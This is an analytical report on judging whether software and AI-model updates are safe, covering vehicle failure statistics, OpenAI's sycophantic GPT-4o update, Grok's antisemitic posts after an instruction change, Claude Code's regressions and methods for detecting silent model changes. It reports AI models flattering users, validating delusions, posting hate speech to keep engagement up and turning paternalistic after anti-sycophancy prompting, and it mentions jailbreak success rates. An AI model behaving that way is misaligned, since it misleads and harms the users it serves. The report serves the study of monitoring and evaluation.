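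Choosing tests carefully can reduce the number needed. Suppose the update can only matter in the 1 in 50 bus encounters where the software detects that the car may be in the bus's way, and all failures occur in those encounters. Then about 460 tests of that kind can replace the 23,000 random ones. Engineers can look for such cases by running both versions on the same recorded encounters and examining those where the versions act differently.

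In the August release, engineers had changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, and the failure appeared when the car used those predictions to decide whether it was blocking a bus. A test of the predictions' accuracy alone might have missed it. Targeted tests therefore need to cover the features that use the changed part, and some random tests are still needed in case the engineers have overlooked such a feature.

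An assessor also needs to know the type of each failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) extends the method to records with failures of uncertain type. If a system has failed twice and each failure could be either of two types, the assessor calculates the confidence for each of the three possible splits and uses the lowest. In the Waymo case, a reliable list of which violations came from the recalled fault and which from remote assistance could therefore support a stronger claim without more driving.

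### Why "no worse" needs a precise meaning

An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one still isn't justified in treating it as a copy. Littlewood and colleagues prove that if the assessor starts from their beliefs about the old system, their results for the new one will be too optimistic once it has passed some tests.

An invented example shows how this happens. An assessor thinks the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands. The replacement then passes 1,000 tests. If it is a copy of the old system, it is almost certainly perfect, because a system that fails once in 100 demands would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all. The expected failure probability falls to about 1 in 2.3 million.

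But the replacement might have removed only most of the old system's faults, which can make the remaining ones harder to find. For example, it might be perfect if the old system was, and otherwise fail once in 1,000 demands. It would then never be worse than the old system, but a flawed version would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. After it passes, the expected failure probability is about 1 in 3,700, over 600 times higher than for the copy.

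Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, examine the basis for claiming that a new version is "no worse" than the old one. They keep the assumption that failures are independent, and combine failure-free records of both versions with a stated confidence in the improvement. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, a record of past use counts only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. Salako and colleagues think this may be too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. They find that a well-supported claim of improvement can greatly increase confidence in the new system, but sometimes adds nothing.

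The result depends partly on whether the assessor's doubt about the replacement varies with how good the old system is. An assessor might give the old system only a 5% chance of being excellent and be 99% sure that its replacement will be no worse. All of the 1% doubt could fall within that 5%, because an excellent system is the hardest to match. If years of service then show that the old system is excellent, the assessor's confidence that the replacement is no worse could drop to 80%. Salako and colleagues therefore distinguish overall confidence from confidence that holds equally whether the old system is good or bad, since only the second kind avoids this drop.

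The design of an update can also justify more confidence. If engineers add an independent monitor that can stop the car but can't otherwise interfere with it, the new system should fail only in situations where the old one would also have failed. Retraining the model that predicts traffic doesn't give this assurance, because it can change how the car behaves in situations it used to handle well.

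### When the old record is too pessimistic

Engineers may object that this caution is misplaced, since many updates fix known faults. If an update removed the fault that caused most of the old version's failures, the old record makes the new version look worse than it is. By this reasoning, the 12 citations should not count against the repaired software.

The objection is sound if the fix works and breaks nothing else. Salako and colleagues list fault removal as an example of improvement, but note that fixes sometimes introduce new faults. They would limit the assessor's confidence according to how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable. A company with a long release history can count those cases.

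Consider a version that failed 10 times in 100,000 encounters, eight of them because of a fault that engineers have since tried to remove. A complete repair would leave 2 failures per 100,000. Now give the complete repair a 90% chance, no effect a 9% chance, and a new fault that causes 1 failure in 100 encounters a 1% chance. The expected number per 100,000 is

0.90 × 2 + 0.09 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 12.7.

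That is higher than before the repair, even though the repair will probably succeed. The possible new fault accounts for 10 of the 12.7, and a few hundred tests without a failure would make that fault much less likely. The company would then have a good case for expecting fewer failures than the old record implies.

Removing old failures from the count before that evidence exists would be a mistake. Companies try to fix almost every serious failure, so if each attempted fix removed that failure from the count, every new release would start with almost no serious failures on record. The successful miles from earlier versions would still count, so the claimed failure rate would keep falling whether or not the fixes worked.

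## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a new version that passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them to win their approval. Fortune reported that when one user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet", it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, whereas Waymo could at least count how often its cars passed a stopped school bus. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

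### The checks and which of them could stop a launch

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, engineers test many small changes to the training separately, combine them in one model and then put that model through the checks shown in the table.

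| Check | What it examines | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to fixed sets of questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Whether the model behaves well in conversation with experienced staff | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Good enough to proceed to A/B tests |
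| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who get the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI describes only the safety evaluations as able to block a launch. Even among these, it used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes some of what happened inside the company, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidates for the April update and A/B tested the handful that scored best. Users preferred one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to validate users and keep them talking, but managers released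 it.

### Changes that looked good one at a time

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

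For example, suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 point above a flattering one. Two changes to the training each add 0.6 points to the flattering reply's score. With either change alone, the honest reply still scores 0.4 points higher, but with both, the flattering reply scores 0.2 points higher and training starts to favour flattery. Engineers who tested each change separately would have found the model honest both times.

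Ten changes can combine in 1,013 ways, so testing every combination is impractical, and a company has to rely on testing the final model. OpenAI did this, but its tests did not measure sycophancy.

This explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI's account includes no results from retraining the model with one change left out at a time, which would show how much each contributed. Other research shows that training for one trait can affect another. A 2026 *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026), found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

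The thumbs data may also have strengthened a tendency GPT-4o already had. The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, as quoted by ziyunli, reported that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day.

### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did | What users had |
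|---|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the rollout | The March or the April version |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout | The April version |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt | The April model with new instructions |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours | A mixture |
| Tuesday 29 April | Announced the reversion in its release notes | The March model |

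The emergency prompt was itself a new version. Goldman (2025) quotes both the original prompt and its replacement, as extracted by a user known as Pliny. The original included an instruction to "match the user's vibe", and the replacement included one to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, OpenAI staff said that the original system message had unintended effects. Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, told Goldman that a model given an instruction like the new one might learn to avoid flattery only when it would be obvious.

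The rollback probably did not restore the exact version that people had used on 23 April. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the safety testing of a later model, mentions that the company also changed the system prompt of the GPT-4o model that stayed in service.

### An assumption carried over without a measurement

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. But OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its launch process, so it had no measurements of how sycophantic earlier versions were. It could only assume that the next version would be about as acceptable as the last.

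That assumption was doubtful even for the March version. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the one from March, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI went back to the March version anyway to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, so the rollback undid only the latest decline.

The A/B test made the problem worse because it partly measured what the training had rewarded. OpenAI trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, then counted those ratings as evidence that the model was good. If users like flattery, a more flattering model will pass such a test more easily.

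The expert testers were the only people in the process who noticed a problem. OpenAI says its internal testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results, but then managers would have known less than their staff. OpenAI admits that launching the update was the wrong decision.

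### What an independent board would have seen

Even if an independent board had received the same results before the launch, a stopping boundary would not have helped, because nobody was counting sycophantic replies. If the board had treated users returning to the chatbot daily as a benefit, HH would have looked like a success.

But a board with no stake in daily usage could have asked the uneasy experts what bothered them, then asked for a sample of replies from both groups in the A/B test. The test already had a control group, as a drug trial does, and lacked only a measure of sycophancy. If the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10%, raters would have needed only about 430 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Nobody outside OpenAI could have done this before the launch. Neowin (2025) reported that even afterwards, developers could not reach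 the new version through the API.

A rule that discarded all earlier evidence at each update would not have caught the fault, because OpenAI had already tested the new model afresh and repeating those tests would have produced another pass. Requiring the company to list its claims about each version could have worked better. The Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but anyone asked for evidence that the April version met this standard would have found none.

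### The case that the process worked

OpenAI saw the problem within two days of completing the rollout and reversed the update about two days later, whereas Waymo's school-bus fault lasted from August to November. OpenAI argues that no set of evaluations will catch everything and that real use reveals subtle problems. It was also unusually open about its mistake. Willison (2025), a programmer, compared OpenAI's account to "a good outage postmortem", though he thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the experts.

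A later case supports this view better. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it because automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content. In April, OpenAI had relied heavily on users noticing and disliking the fault.

People who enjoy flattery may never complain about it. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received emails from users who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases do not show how common such crises are, whether the chatbot caused them, or whether the April version was involved. But OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress, so its monitoring could easily have missed such cases.

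Fast rollback is a valuable second line of defence, but it would have been more valuable with a slower rollout. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. Releasing the update to 1% of them first would still have reached 5 million people, presumably enough to produce the same complaints.

### The promise to measure behaviour and block launches

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as grounds to block a launch, even if A/B test results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, to offer some updates to volunteers first, and to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

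OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. In August 2025, its GPT-5 system card reported offline scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so these scores may overstate the new model's improvement. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The card gives no score for the withdrawn April version, so it doesn't show what a proper test would have found, a question Adler had raised in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025).

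In October 2025 OpenAI published safety results for an incremental update to GPT-5. The results compared two date-stamped versions of its default model on new tests for mental health and emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI then made these tests part of its standard review before launch. The next month it released GPT-5.1 Instant and reported the model's scores in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

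| Replies within policy on difficult conversations | 15 August version | 3 October version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |

Between October and November, the failure rate on mental health rose from 5.6% to 11.7%, and the rate on emotional reliance almost quadrupled. OpenAI called these slight regressions and launched the model, GPT-5.1 Instant. It noted that the conversations were deliberately difficult and that the model still performed better than the August version. Early A/B test results suggested a small improvement on mental health and a small decline on emotional reliance, both with low confidence.

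That decision may have been reasonable, but the addendum does not specify what result would have blocked the launch. A rule that allowed a drop of at most 5 points from the best earlier version would have blocked it because of the mental health score. The addendum also contains no sycophancy score. Commercial pressure had also continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT had declared a "Code Orange" over competition and circulated a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

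Testing has since become more realistic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users whose messages respond to what the model says, which avoids the main problem with replaying old conversations. OpenAI reported that declines on emotional reliance were "not statistically significant". This is weaker evidence than passing a non-inferiority test, because a small test can miss a real decline.

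### The promise to announce subtle updates

OpenAI's record of announcing model changes is mixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* include a notice from 12 May 2025 about a minor change to GPT-4o's system instructions, and a June notice that describes a voice update and its known limitations. But the notes recorded only the withdrawal of the o4-mini version, not its release.

On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons at two of its settings, and accidentally at a third. The reductions first appeared in the notes on 4 February, 25 days later. Unless OpenAI had announced them elsewhere, the update was silent until then. Notices about several 2026 updates to the Instant models describe improvements but no limitations.

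### Whether later models are less sycophantic

Outside researchers have found some improvement. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) found GPT-5 in ChatGPT less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but still counted about one sycophantic behaviour per reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found no significant trend since 2024. All the models it compared gave more arguments for the user's position than against it.

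Reducing sycophancy can also create new faults. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models with an ordinary system prompt and with one that told them to put accuracy first. The second prompt cut GPT-6 Astra's sycophancy rate from 27.4% to 3.1%. But the model's failure rate rose from 0.9% to 15.5% on a separate set of cases meant to catch models that had become paternalistic. About half of the new failures across the eight models were severe.

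A model can also score well on sycophancy by refusing to change its mind. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models more likely to adopt a user's position were also more likely to adopt one from a source described as reliable. OpenAI's emergency prompt could have had either side effect, so a test that counted only flattery could not have shown that the prompt was safe.

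## Grok and Claude Code: behaviour that changed through instructions and settings

OpenAI retrained GPT-4o for its April 2025 update, so a rule that restarted monitoring whenever the weights changed would at least have applied. Since then, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company) and Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) have had serious faults in products whose weights stayed the same.

### Sixteen hours of old instructions

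Grok is xAI's chatbot, which replies to people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, sometimes without any prompting, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to code upstream of the bot at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly brought back a set of deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" in a passage quoted by Wccftech.

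xAI searched for the responsible lines by ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see whether the fault goes away. It identified three. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to reinforce whatever the thread already contained, including hate speech.

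Another possible cause is a change xAI made to Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, which told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The timing fits xAI's explanation better, because the company saw the bad replies the morning after the code update. But xAI's statement includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell whether the old instructions would have done as much damage without the newer one.

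### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code is an assistant that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands. In March and April 2026, many users complained that it had become worse. On 23 April, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the models. This was a loss of quality, not a safety incident, but Anthropic explained in unusual detail why its checks failed.

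The table gives Anthropic's dates for someone who used the model Opus 4.6 throughout.

| Period in 2026 | Default reasoning effort | Fault that discards earlier reasoning | Length limit in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 4 March | High | No | No |
| 4–25 March | Medium | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Medium | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | High | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | High | No | No |
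| 16–19 April | High | No | Yes |
| From 20 April | High | No | No |

Reasoning effort controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen, so Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort slightly reduced intelligence but made delays much shorter, and the company judged the trade-off worthwhile. It told users about the change in a dialog box and made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default. After more complaints, Anthropic decided it had made the wrong trade-off.

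The second change was meant to save money for users who returned to an old session. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so its reasons for earlier edits remain available to it. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of the conversation, which makes the next request cheaper. If the user is away for too long, the copy expires and the program must process the whole conversation again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that for a very long conversation, this could use up a significant part of a user's allowance in one message. Anthropic therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour.

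Because of a bug, the program kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. Claude worked with less and less record of why it had done things, and became forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped later requests from matching the cached copy, so those requests cost more. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users whose allowances were running out too fast.

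This bug passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Some people regularly use stale sessions, although Anthropic calls them a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 open on his computer and estimated that he prompted more in stale sessions than in recent ones.

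The third change came with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be wordy. Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing showed no decline on the evaluations Anthropic had chosen. During its investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line.

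A drop that small is hard to measure. Suppose a model normally completes 70% of an evaluation's tasks and a new prompt lowers this to 67%. An engineer who ran the old and new prompts on separate sets of tasks would need about 3,800 tasks for each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running both prompts on the same tasks would reduce this to about 860, if the two prompts led to different results on one task in ten.

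A broader set of evaluations also produces more false alarms, and Anthropic does not report how many evaluations it ran or the margin of error on the 3%. Withdrawing the line was still sensible because it had little downside.

### Why the total looked like ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not easily distinguish the reports from normal variation in user feedback. The changes affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

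An invented example shows how averaging hides a fault like the caching bug. Suppose one session in ten resumes after an idle hour, and the bug raises the share of those sessions that end in a complaint from 2% to 6%. The complaint rate for all sessions rises only from 2.0% to 2.4%. An analyst would need about 21,000 sessions from before the change and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. If the analyst looked only at resumed sessions, about 370 from each period would be enough. But the analyst would have to think of separating them, and nobody at Anthropic had a reason to until they suspected the bug.

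Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another theory, that users had simply got used to the tool and now noticed its flaws. Nolan's *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (2026) reports that others suspected Anthropic of rationing scarce computing power. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

A known change can also draw attention away from an undiscovered one. In early April, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, explained the lower effort setting and how to raise it. A user replied that Claude was rushing its work even at high effort. Cherny asked for a report so that the team could see whether there was a problem or whether this was "within variance". The request was reasonable, but the caching bug was present at the time, and raising the effort setting would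 not have fixed it.

### What a dated log can rule out

With a complete log of changes, an investigator can eliminate some causes by comparing dates. For example, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ considers these symptoms a close match for the three changes that Anthropic identified as causes. But Laurenzo dated most of the fall in reasoning depth, about 67%, to before the end of February, when Anthropic had not yet made any of the three changes.

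Cherny pointed to a different change, on 9 February, which let the model decide how long to think. He also noted that Anthropic had started to hide reasoning from the interface, so saved transcripts no longer contained it. He thought this had probably affected the analysis. The audit's findings might therefore reflect a real change in behaviour, a change in what the files recorded, or both.

Anthropic's dated *Changelog* for Claude Code lists 38 releases from 4 March to 18 April, nearly six a week. It records the lower effort setting on 4 March, but the same-day entries do not mention the deletion of old reasoning on 26 March, the repair on 10 April or the length limit on 16 April. Unless Anthropic disclosed them elsewhere, the deletion of reasoning was a silent update for four weeks and the length limit for one.

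Even the effort entries leave gaps. The 4 March entry mentions subscribers on the Max and Team plans. The 7 April entry records a return to high effort for Team and Enterprise customers and for people who pay through an API key or a cloud provider. No entry up to 18 April records the same change for Max subscribers, although Anthropic's later account dates the reversal to 7 April and mentions no exception. If the log is right, some rows of the table above are wrong for Max subscribers. A log meant to help with attribution has to record who got each change as well as when.

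Dates also can't separate the effects of changes made on the same day. The length limit and Opus 4.7 both appeared on 16 April, so anyone who switched to the new model that day got both. People who stayed on Opus 4.6 still got the limit. If their results also got worse, the new model could not be the reason.

### Staggered rollouts and held-back groups

In a staggered rollout, a company gives an update to a small share of users first and to the rest in later waves. If complaints rise in each wave soon after it gets the update, the update is probably responsible, because another cause, such as a critical news story, would raise complaints in every wave at once.

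Claude Code's changes already reached people at different times, but this made the problem harder to diagnose because the timing depended on their subscription plans, settings and working habits. Someone who leaves sessions open overnight may also give Claude longer and harder tasks, and so complain more often even without a change. Staggered releases help with diagnosis only if the company chooses the people in each wave at random and records who they are.

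A held-back group is a random share of users whom a company leaves on the old version. It can reveal that something has gone wrong, but not which change is responsible if several have happened since the split. To find that out, the company has to assign each change separately. Between 26 March and 6 April, for example, Anthropic could have divided users at random into four groups. The complaint rates in this table are invented and apply to sessions resumed after an idle hour.

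| Default effort | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning discarded |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Medium | 2.5% | 4.5% |

With a single held-back group, the company would see only the difference between 2.0% and 4.5%. With four groups, it can see that medium effort alone adds half a point and the bug alone adds one point. Together they add 2.5 points, one more than the sum of their separate effects. This extra point would matter to an engineer deciding what to repair first, because repairing the bug removes 2 of the 2.5 points, while restoring high effort removes only 1.5.

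This method uses data efficiently because every session contributes to the estimates for both changes. Detecting the extra harm from a combination takes more data. With 5,000 sessions in each group, the average effect of the bug would be about six times its standard error, while the extra point from the combination would be only about twice its standard error.

Holding back a whole release can leave users exposed to security flaws. On 9 April, Anthropic fixed a flaw that let a disguised command run without the user's permission and could lead to arbitrary code execution. To make a comparison without this risk, a company should hold back only the change it wants to study and give everyone the security fixes. It can do this with feature flags, which are switches it sets remotely for particular users. But two people with the same release number may then have different versions, so the log has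 to include the flags too.

### Removing one change at a time

Rollout experiments measure how a change affects users, while ablation removes the change and measures the difference in tests. Ablation is faster and exposes fewer people to the fault. It worked for Grok's instructions and Claude Code's length limit because engineers could reproduce the bad behaviour and easily remove a line. It would not have revealed the caching bug in tests that never left a session idle, because those tests gave the same result with and without the change.

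Removing one item at a time can also give the wrong answer. Suppose either of two lines in Grok's instructions was enough to cause the hateful replies. An engineer who removed each in turn would still see hateful replies, because the other line was still there, and might wrongly conclude that neither line mattered. Three suspect lines have only eight possible combinations, so engineers can test them all. For longer lists, they can also start from instructions without the suspect lines and add them one at a time.

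The opposite mistake is to blame one line for an effect that several lines caused together. Anthropic says that the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. If the harm came entirely from the combination, removing one of the other changes might have restored quality equally well. The 3% is therefore the effect of removing the length limit from that particular prompt, and the effect could be different in the next prompt.

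### What Anthropic promised and what happened later

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce intelligence will also get a gradual rollout and a "soak period" of limited use before wider release. More employees will use the exact public build, and new tools will make prompt changes easier to review. Anthropic also found that Opus 4.7 could detect the caching bug when given enough context, while Opus 4.6 could not, so it is giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code.

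These remedies address the failures well, especially the problems of different builds and narrow evaluations. But Anthropic did not promise to keep a held-back group or to publish every change to the system prompt. It created an account on X to explain product decisions, which is useful, but the company chooses which decisions to explain.

The later evidence is limited. InfoQ reports that after Anthropic said it had withdrawn the 25-word limit, a Reddit user found that the system prompt still contained instructions to be brief. The user quotes a request to be "short and concise", which is different from a 25-word cap, so Anthropic could have removed the cap and left other instructions in place. The user also wrote a script that countered five suspected faults at once, and said that the script improved the results. InfoQ treats this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the reported improvement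 can't show which of the five faults mattered, or whether the cap mattered at all.

Disclosure seems to have improved in at least one respect. In November 2026 Anthropic logged the removal of an earlier fix and warned that Claude's earlier reasoning "can now be dropped" when users resume some older conversations. It had not mentioned a similar change in March. Also in November, it added a setting that makes Claude Code use built-in defaults instead of fetching feature flags, which should help users keep part of their configuration constant. Neither entry shows whether Anthropic ran the evaluations and soak periods it had promised.

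### A rule that watches only the weights

A monitoring plan that restarted only when the weights changed would have kept counting Grok's earlier record as current evidence after the night of 7 July. It would also have treated Opus 4.6 in Claude Code as one unchanged system from the beginning of March to the end of April, and pooled sessions with and without the caching bug.

The rule would have restarted monitoring on 16 April for people who moved to Opus 4.7. Their new record would have begun with four days under the length limit. An analyst who assumed that only the model had changed would have blamed the model for any effects of the limit.

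Safety evidence has the same weakness. The disguised-command flaw was in Claude Code's permission checks, which are outside the model. A model could score the same on every safety test before and after such a flaw appeared, even though the product had become much more dangerous.

Restarting everything at each release would also be impractical. With 38 releases in 46 days, the average record would last little more than a day, and many of those releases only fixed crashes or display problems. The company has to sort its changes before releasing them, and it can't rely on how small they look. Anthropic's instruction limiting length was only two sentences long, and its caching change was meant to delete some old text once.

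## Detecting silent updates from outside the company

Anthropic could trace the complaints about Claude Code to three changes because it had records of what it had changed and when. An outside auditor usually has to find out first whether anything changed, because that determines which results can be pooled. Counts of harmful replies rarely show whether a system changed. For example, an unchanged system could easily give 2 harmful replies to 5,000 questions in May and 3 to another 5,000 in June.

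A model's name gives some indication of whether the model may change. A *snapshot* is a fixed version with its own identifier, often a date. An *alias* is a general name that the developer can point at one snapshot after another, so customers who use it get updates automatically. A customer who "pins" a snapshot expects no updates, but the developer may still change the filters, software or hardware around the model.

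### Two snapshots of GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the best-known study of changing models, gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The snapshots had different names, so the study did not detect a silent update. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as submitted and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) wrongly says this drop happened "without any version change".

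An early response, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the code test had penalised formatting. The June snapshot put its code between the quotation marks that chat programs use to format code, and these made the file invalid. The revised paper of October 2023 supports the objection: once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June snapshot solved 70% of the problems, compared with 52% for the March snapshot. The model's code had improved, but software that ran its answers directly would still have broken.

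The same response criticised a test of whether numbers are prime, because every number in it was prime. On 500 composite numbers, the March snapshot of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June snapshot "composite", so neither seemed able to do the task. The revised paper used 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%. The results probably differ because the critics used only composites with no factor below 30. Most randomly chosen composites have such a factor, which makes them easier to recognise. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

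The June snapshot of GPT-4 was also harder to misuse. It answered 5% of 100 sensitive questions, compared with 21% in March. When the researchers added a popular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, it answered 31%, compared with 78% in March.

Anyone looking for a silent update needs to know how much a model's answers vary without one, which the study also measured. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June, but running the same snapshot twice also changed 2.8% of the answers in one case and 7.0% in the other.

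### A test that sends one letter

Repeating whole benchmarks is expensive. An earlier project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) instead send the letter "x" and ask for a single token in reply.

A token is a word or part of a word. Before a model writes one, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20. Most changes to a model shift these numbers slightly, even if it goes on choosing the same word. But the numbers also vary between identical requests, because the provider's computers process each request alongside other people's and successive requests may go to different chips. One unusual reading therefore proves nothing, and the test has to compare averages:

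1. Send the same query every hour and record the tokens with their log probabilities.
2. Compare two neighbouring windows of 24 readings. Within each window, average each token's log probability. If a token is missing from a reading, use the lowest value in that reading, because the true value can't be higher.
3. For each token, take the difference between the two averages and ignore its sign. Then average these differences over all the tokens.
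4. Check whether the result is larger than chance would explain.

Suppose three tokens average −0.4, −1.8 and −2.6 in the first window, and −0.7, −1.3 and −2.5 in the second. The differences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1, so the result is 0.3. To judge whether that is unusually large, the researcher can randomly split the 48 readings into two groups of 24, recalculate the difference, and repeat this many times. If the system hasn't changed, the result from the real windows should be similar to those from the random splits. If only 2 of 1,000 random splits give 0.3 or more, the *p*-value is 0.002.

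Chauvin and colleagues tried the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models. It could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, or retraining on one example. Its average ROC-AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for a test that used algebra questions and 0.67 for one that compared longer replies. The confidence intervals of the best two overlap, so the method may not be more accurate than the algebra test. But at GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost only $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer replies.

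### Thirty-seven suspected changes

The researchers then checked 189 endpoints (each one model as served by one company) from 10 providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. This gave a combined 42.8 years of observations, or about 375,000 hourly comparisons. A false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 comparisons would produce about 375 false alarms, mostly in clusters because neighbouring comparisons share data.

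The study therefore used a much stricter rule than a *p*-value. It reported a change only if the difference was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. A difference of 1.0 means a typical token's probability has changed by a factor of about 2.7, so the rule would miss many of the small changes the laboratory test could detect.

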